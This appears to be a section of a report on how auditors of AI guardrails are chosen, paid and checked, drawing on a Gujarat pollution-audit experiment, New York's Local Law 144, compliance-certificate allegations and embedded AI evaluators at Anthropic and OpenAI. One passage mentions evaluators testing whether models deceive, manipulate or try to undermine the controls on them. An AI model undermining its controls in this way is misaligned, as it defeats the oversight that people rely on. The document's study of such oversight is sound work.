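The sample of past conversations is the best safeguard, because neither the model nor the bank could have singled out the messages an auditor would later read. If the miss rate is 2% on the test set and 10% on the real conversations, the regulator should use the 10% until the bank can explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as customers phrasing things in ways the auditor didn't anticipate.

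## Who audits, who pays and who may publish

By default, the bank will choose and pay the auditor who runs these tests. The auditor then has a reason to be lenient, because the bank can hire someone else next year and other banks may hear which auditors are strict.

An auditor can be lenient without lying. In the earlier example, disagreement over six doubtful messages meant that the estimated number of misses in one band could be anything from 80 to 140. An auditor who settles every doubtful case in the bank's favour reports 80. If the regulator's limit is 100, the bank passes and will be happy to hire that auditor again. An equally competent auditor who reports 140 loses the bank as a customer. After a few years, most of the auditors still in business may be those who report low numbers, even if none of them invented a result.

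### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

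Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. An audit firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. So many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed most of them only as a formality. Factory owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the scheme because the regulator wasn't following up on the reports.

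Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways.

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot | Factories shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Central payment | A common pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Factories paying for a good result, and auditors skipping measurements to save money |
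| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Auditors inventing readings |
| Bonuses for accuracy (second year only) | The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000 | Careless work |

The changes depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and still invent their readings if nobody re-checked their work. If their work were re-checked but they weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

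Re-checking only 20% of readings will probably cover at least one invented reading if an auditor invents several. The chance is 1 − 0.8^n for n invented readings, which is 67% for five and 89% for ten.

### What the auditors reported and what the factories emitted

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. When the engineering colleges measured the same pollutant, only 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

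The pattern was similar for the other pollutants. These are approximate figures for all of them together:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at those in the old one, so the drop didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

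About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories from both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this. It rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it usually did so, or threatened to, when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed factories' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Having an independent auditor measure a miss rate might likewise make little difference if banks expect no consequences when the rate is high.

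The result for pollution is less certain than the result for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. The experiment tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Two years may also be too short to reveal every problem, since the colleges doing the re-checks could eventually start colluding with auditors.

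A similar system might work even better for guardrails. Pollution varies from day to day, but a second auditor who sends the same test messages to the same version of a guardrail should get nearly the same result. An auditor who reported a 9% miss rate would have trouble explaining a re-check that found 20%.

The cost would be manageable for most firms. Suppose the 2,000 firms in the earlier example pay into a pool that funds an 80-hour test of each firm every four years. At $150 an hour, a test costs $12,000, so the 500 tests a year cost $6 million. Repeating a fifth of them adds $1.2 million. The average firm would pay $3,600 a year, and the regulator could charge a credit union less than a large bank.

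### New York's missing audits

New York City tried a weaker design. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have them independently audited every year. The auditor calculates whether the tool favours applicants of one race or sex over another. The employer must post the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and hires the auditor.

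*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The 373 employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets these conditions.

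An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have hidden a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which. The paper calls this "null compliance", and a law on AI guardrails could easily produce it too. If the law required tests only for chatbots that "substantially influence" borrowing, the bank could decide that its assistant only chats with customers and doesn't need testing.

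Nearly all the audits that employers did post reported an impact ratio above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold in American employment law. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a reason not to post its audit, because it could help a rejected applicant sue. By the paper's calculation, the fine for not complying is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. The posted audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

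The city's enforcement didn't make up for these gaps. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports that the agency examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

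The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city about hiring tools, the city routed only three correctly. Routing every call correctly still wouldn't have helped much, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. A regulator most needs to find the employers that disclose neither their use of AI nor an audit, but the agency had particular trouble finding violations in those cases, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

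The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement could bring more audits, but employers would still choose their auditors, and the law would still set no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be.

### Certificates that come with the software

Companies can also buy software that collects evidence for a security certificate and puts them in touch with an auditor. This saves work, but it may give the auditor a reason to please the software vendor as well as the company being audited. An auditor that gets most of its business through one vendor could lose much of it if the vendor's customers start failing their audits.

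In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup in this market, of exploiting that arrangement. The author, writing as deepdelver (2026) in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper review. The documents included SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an information security standard. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and said its reports resembled one another because they used standard industry templates. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors.

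Customers leaving Delve doesn't prove these allegations. Delve's explanation could well account for similar wording, since two companies that rent servers from the same provider may have much the same controls. It would be a weaker explanation for identical test results at companies with different systems. Repeating the tests at a random sample of Delve's customers could settle this in a way that reading the reports can't.

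IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing liability. A bank that buys a guardrail, a compliance file and an introduction to an auditor from one vendor would take the same risk, even if everyone involved is honest. Zeltser raises a similar concern about AIUC's many roles.

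### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some leading AI developers have recently let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

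| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Limited to a scope agreed with each organization |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | No, the assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

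These terms are much better than an ordinary audit's in one respect, because the evaluators may publish findings that the company dislikes. Payment also seems less of a problem than it was in Gujarat. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for one report, only free use of its models. OpenAI's agreements address conflicts of interest through disclosures and "cool off periods", according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

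That METR report also shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto over publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. They at least know this, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A bank's auditor should have the same right to disclose redactions, since an audit report with undisclosed redactions could look like a clean result.

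The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR acknowledges), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last objection seems the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence that it hasn't become timid, though a company could still end the arrangement after too many embarrassing reports.

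OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

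A team from Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI judging how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work.

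Apollo soon had reason to use that right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite finding. An auditor without this right might have had to publish a vague report that readers could mistake for a pass.

A good evaluation needs more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Tests are hard to repeat when only one team is allowed inside. In Gujarat, a second team checked the first team's work, but neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI arrangement seems to include a similar check.

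All of these agreements cover developers of the most advanced models, not the many banks, shops and hospitals that buy a guardrail and put a chatbot on a website. An evaluator at OpenAI might discover that a model gives risky financial advice, but wouldn't learn that a particular bank left its filter in detect mode. Stationing six evaluators at every bank isn't feasible, so deployers need a cheaper system.

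### Licences for private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI companies. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of the licensed regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

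Later proposals added legal protection. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version combined these licensed verifiers with a safe harbour like those described earlier, giving certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

Legal protection could fix one of the problems in New York, where an employer that posts a bad audit may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. A bank has more reason to invite a verifier in if it expects some protection in return.

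But protection also makes a lenient verifier more attractive. Suppose a strict verifier charges $5,000 and passes 60% of banks, while a lenient one charges $25,000 and passes all of them. If a certificate is worth V to the bank, its expected gain is

strict verifier: 0.6 × V − 5,000

lenient verifier: V − 25,000

The lenient verifier is the better choice for the bank whenever V, the certificate's value to the bank, is more than $50,000. A certificate that brings in $30,000 of new business wouldn't justify paying for leniency, but one that also prevents $500,000 of lawsuits would.

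A licence doesn't solve this by itself. The auditors in Gujarat had licences that the regulator could take away, but 29% of their readings still falsely showed compliance. Licensed verifiers would also need to be assigned by lot, paid from a pool and re-checked, as in the experiment. Assignment by lot conflicts with the idea of a market, because verifiers couldn't compete for customers. They could compete on accuracy instead, if the regulator gave more work to those whose results match the re-checks.

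The safe harbour should also cover only what the verifier examined. If the verifier tested the bank's guardrail in English for unlawful investment advice, the certificate shouldn't protect the bank when the assistant leaks account details in Polish. The protection could lapse if the bank changes its settings or fails a re-check.

### When the audit becomes the ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that more auditing would solve problems like these. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and the environment. He argued that it spread because governments and the public wanted reassurance, and that there was little evidence of how well it worked. Auditors often examined an organization's system for controlling its work instead of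 the work itself. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, the usual response was to demand more audits.

Power saw two ways for audits to go wrong inside an organization. The first is decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan had described. The bank could set up a small team to prepare files for the auditor while everyone else carried on as before. The second, which Power called colonization, occurs when people organize their work around the audit. The bank's engineers might spend their time raising the guardrail's score on the auditor's test messages and neglect customer complaints because nobody scores those.

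Several designs in this section are vulnerable to this objection. A management system certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, is very close to what Power described, since the auditor mostly checks how the bank checks itself. Local Law 144 produces documents but attaches no direct consequences to their results. Embedded evaluators partly answer the objection because they examine the work itself, but the company decides how much of it they see.

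The Gujarat experiment gives the best answer. The old audit scheme was a ritual in Power's sense, in which auditors made up pollution figures and the regulator barely read them. In the experiment, re-checkers went back and measured the smoke and water. The researchers also measured pollution after the audits had ended, to test whether the audit system had reduced it.

Re-checks could become a ritual too if the people doing them grew careless or friendly with the auditors. One safeguard, which Duflo and colleagues mention from economic theory, is to plant faults and see whether the auditor reports them. With the bank's permission, a regulator could switch off a filter in a test copy of the chatbot before the auditor arrives. If an audit firm found 12 of 20 planted faults, the regulator would know that the firm's miss rate was about 40%.

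Planted faults only cover problems that somebody thought of, so the regulator would also need something like the final survey in Gujarat. Six months after the audits, it could ask a random sample of borrowers what the assistant had told them and find out how many had fallen behind on their payments.
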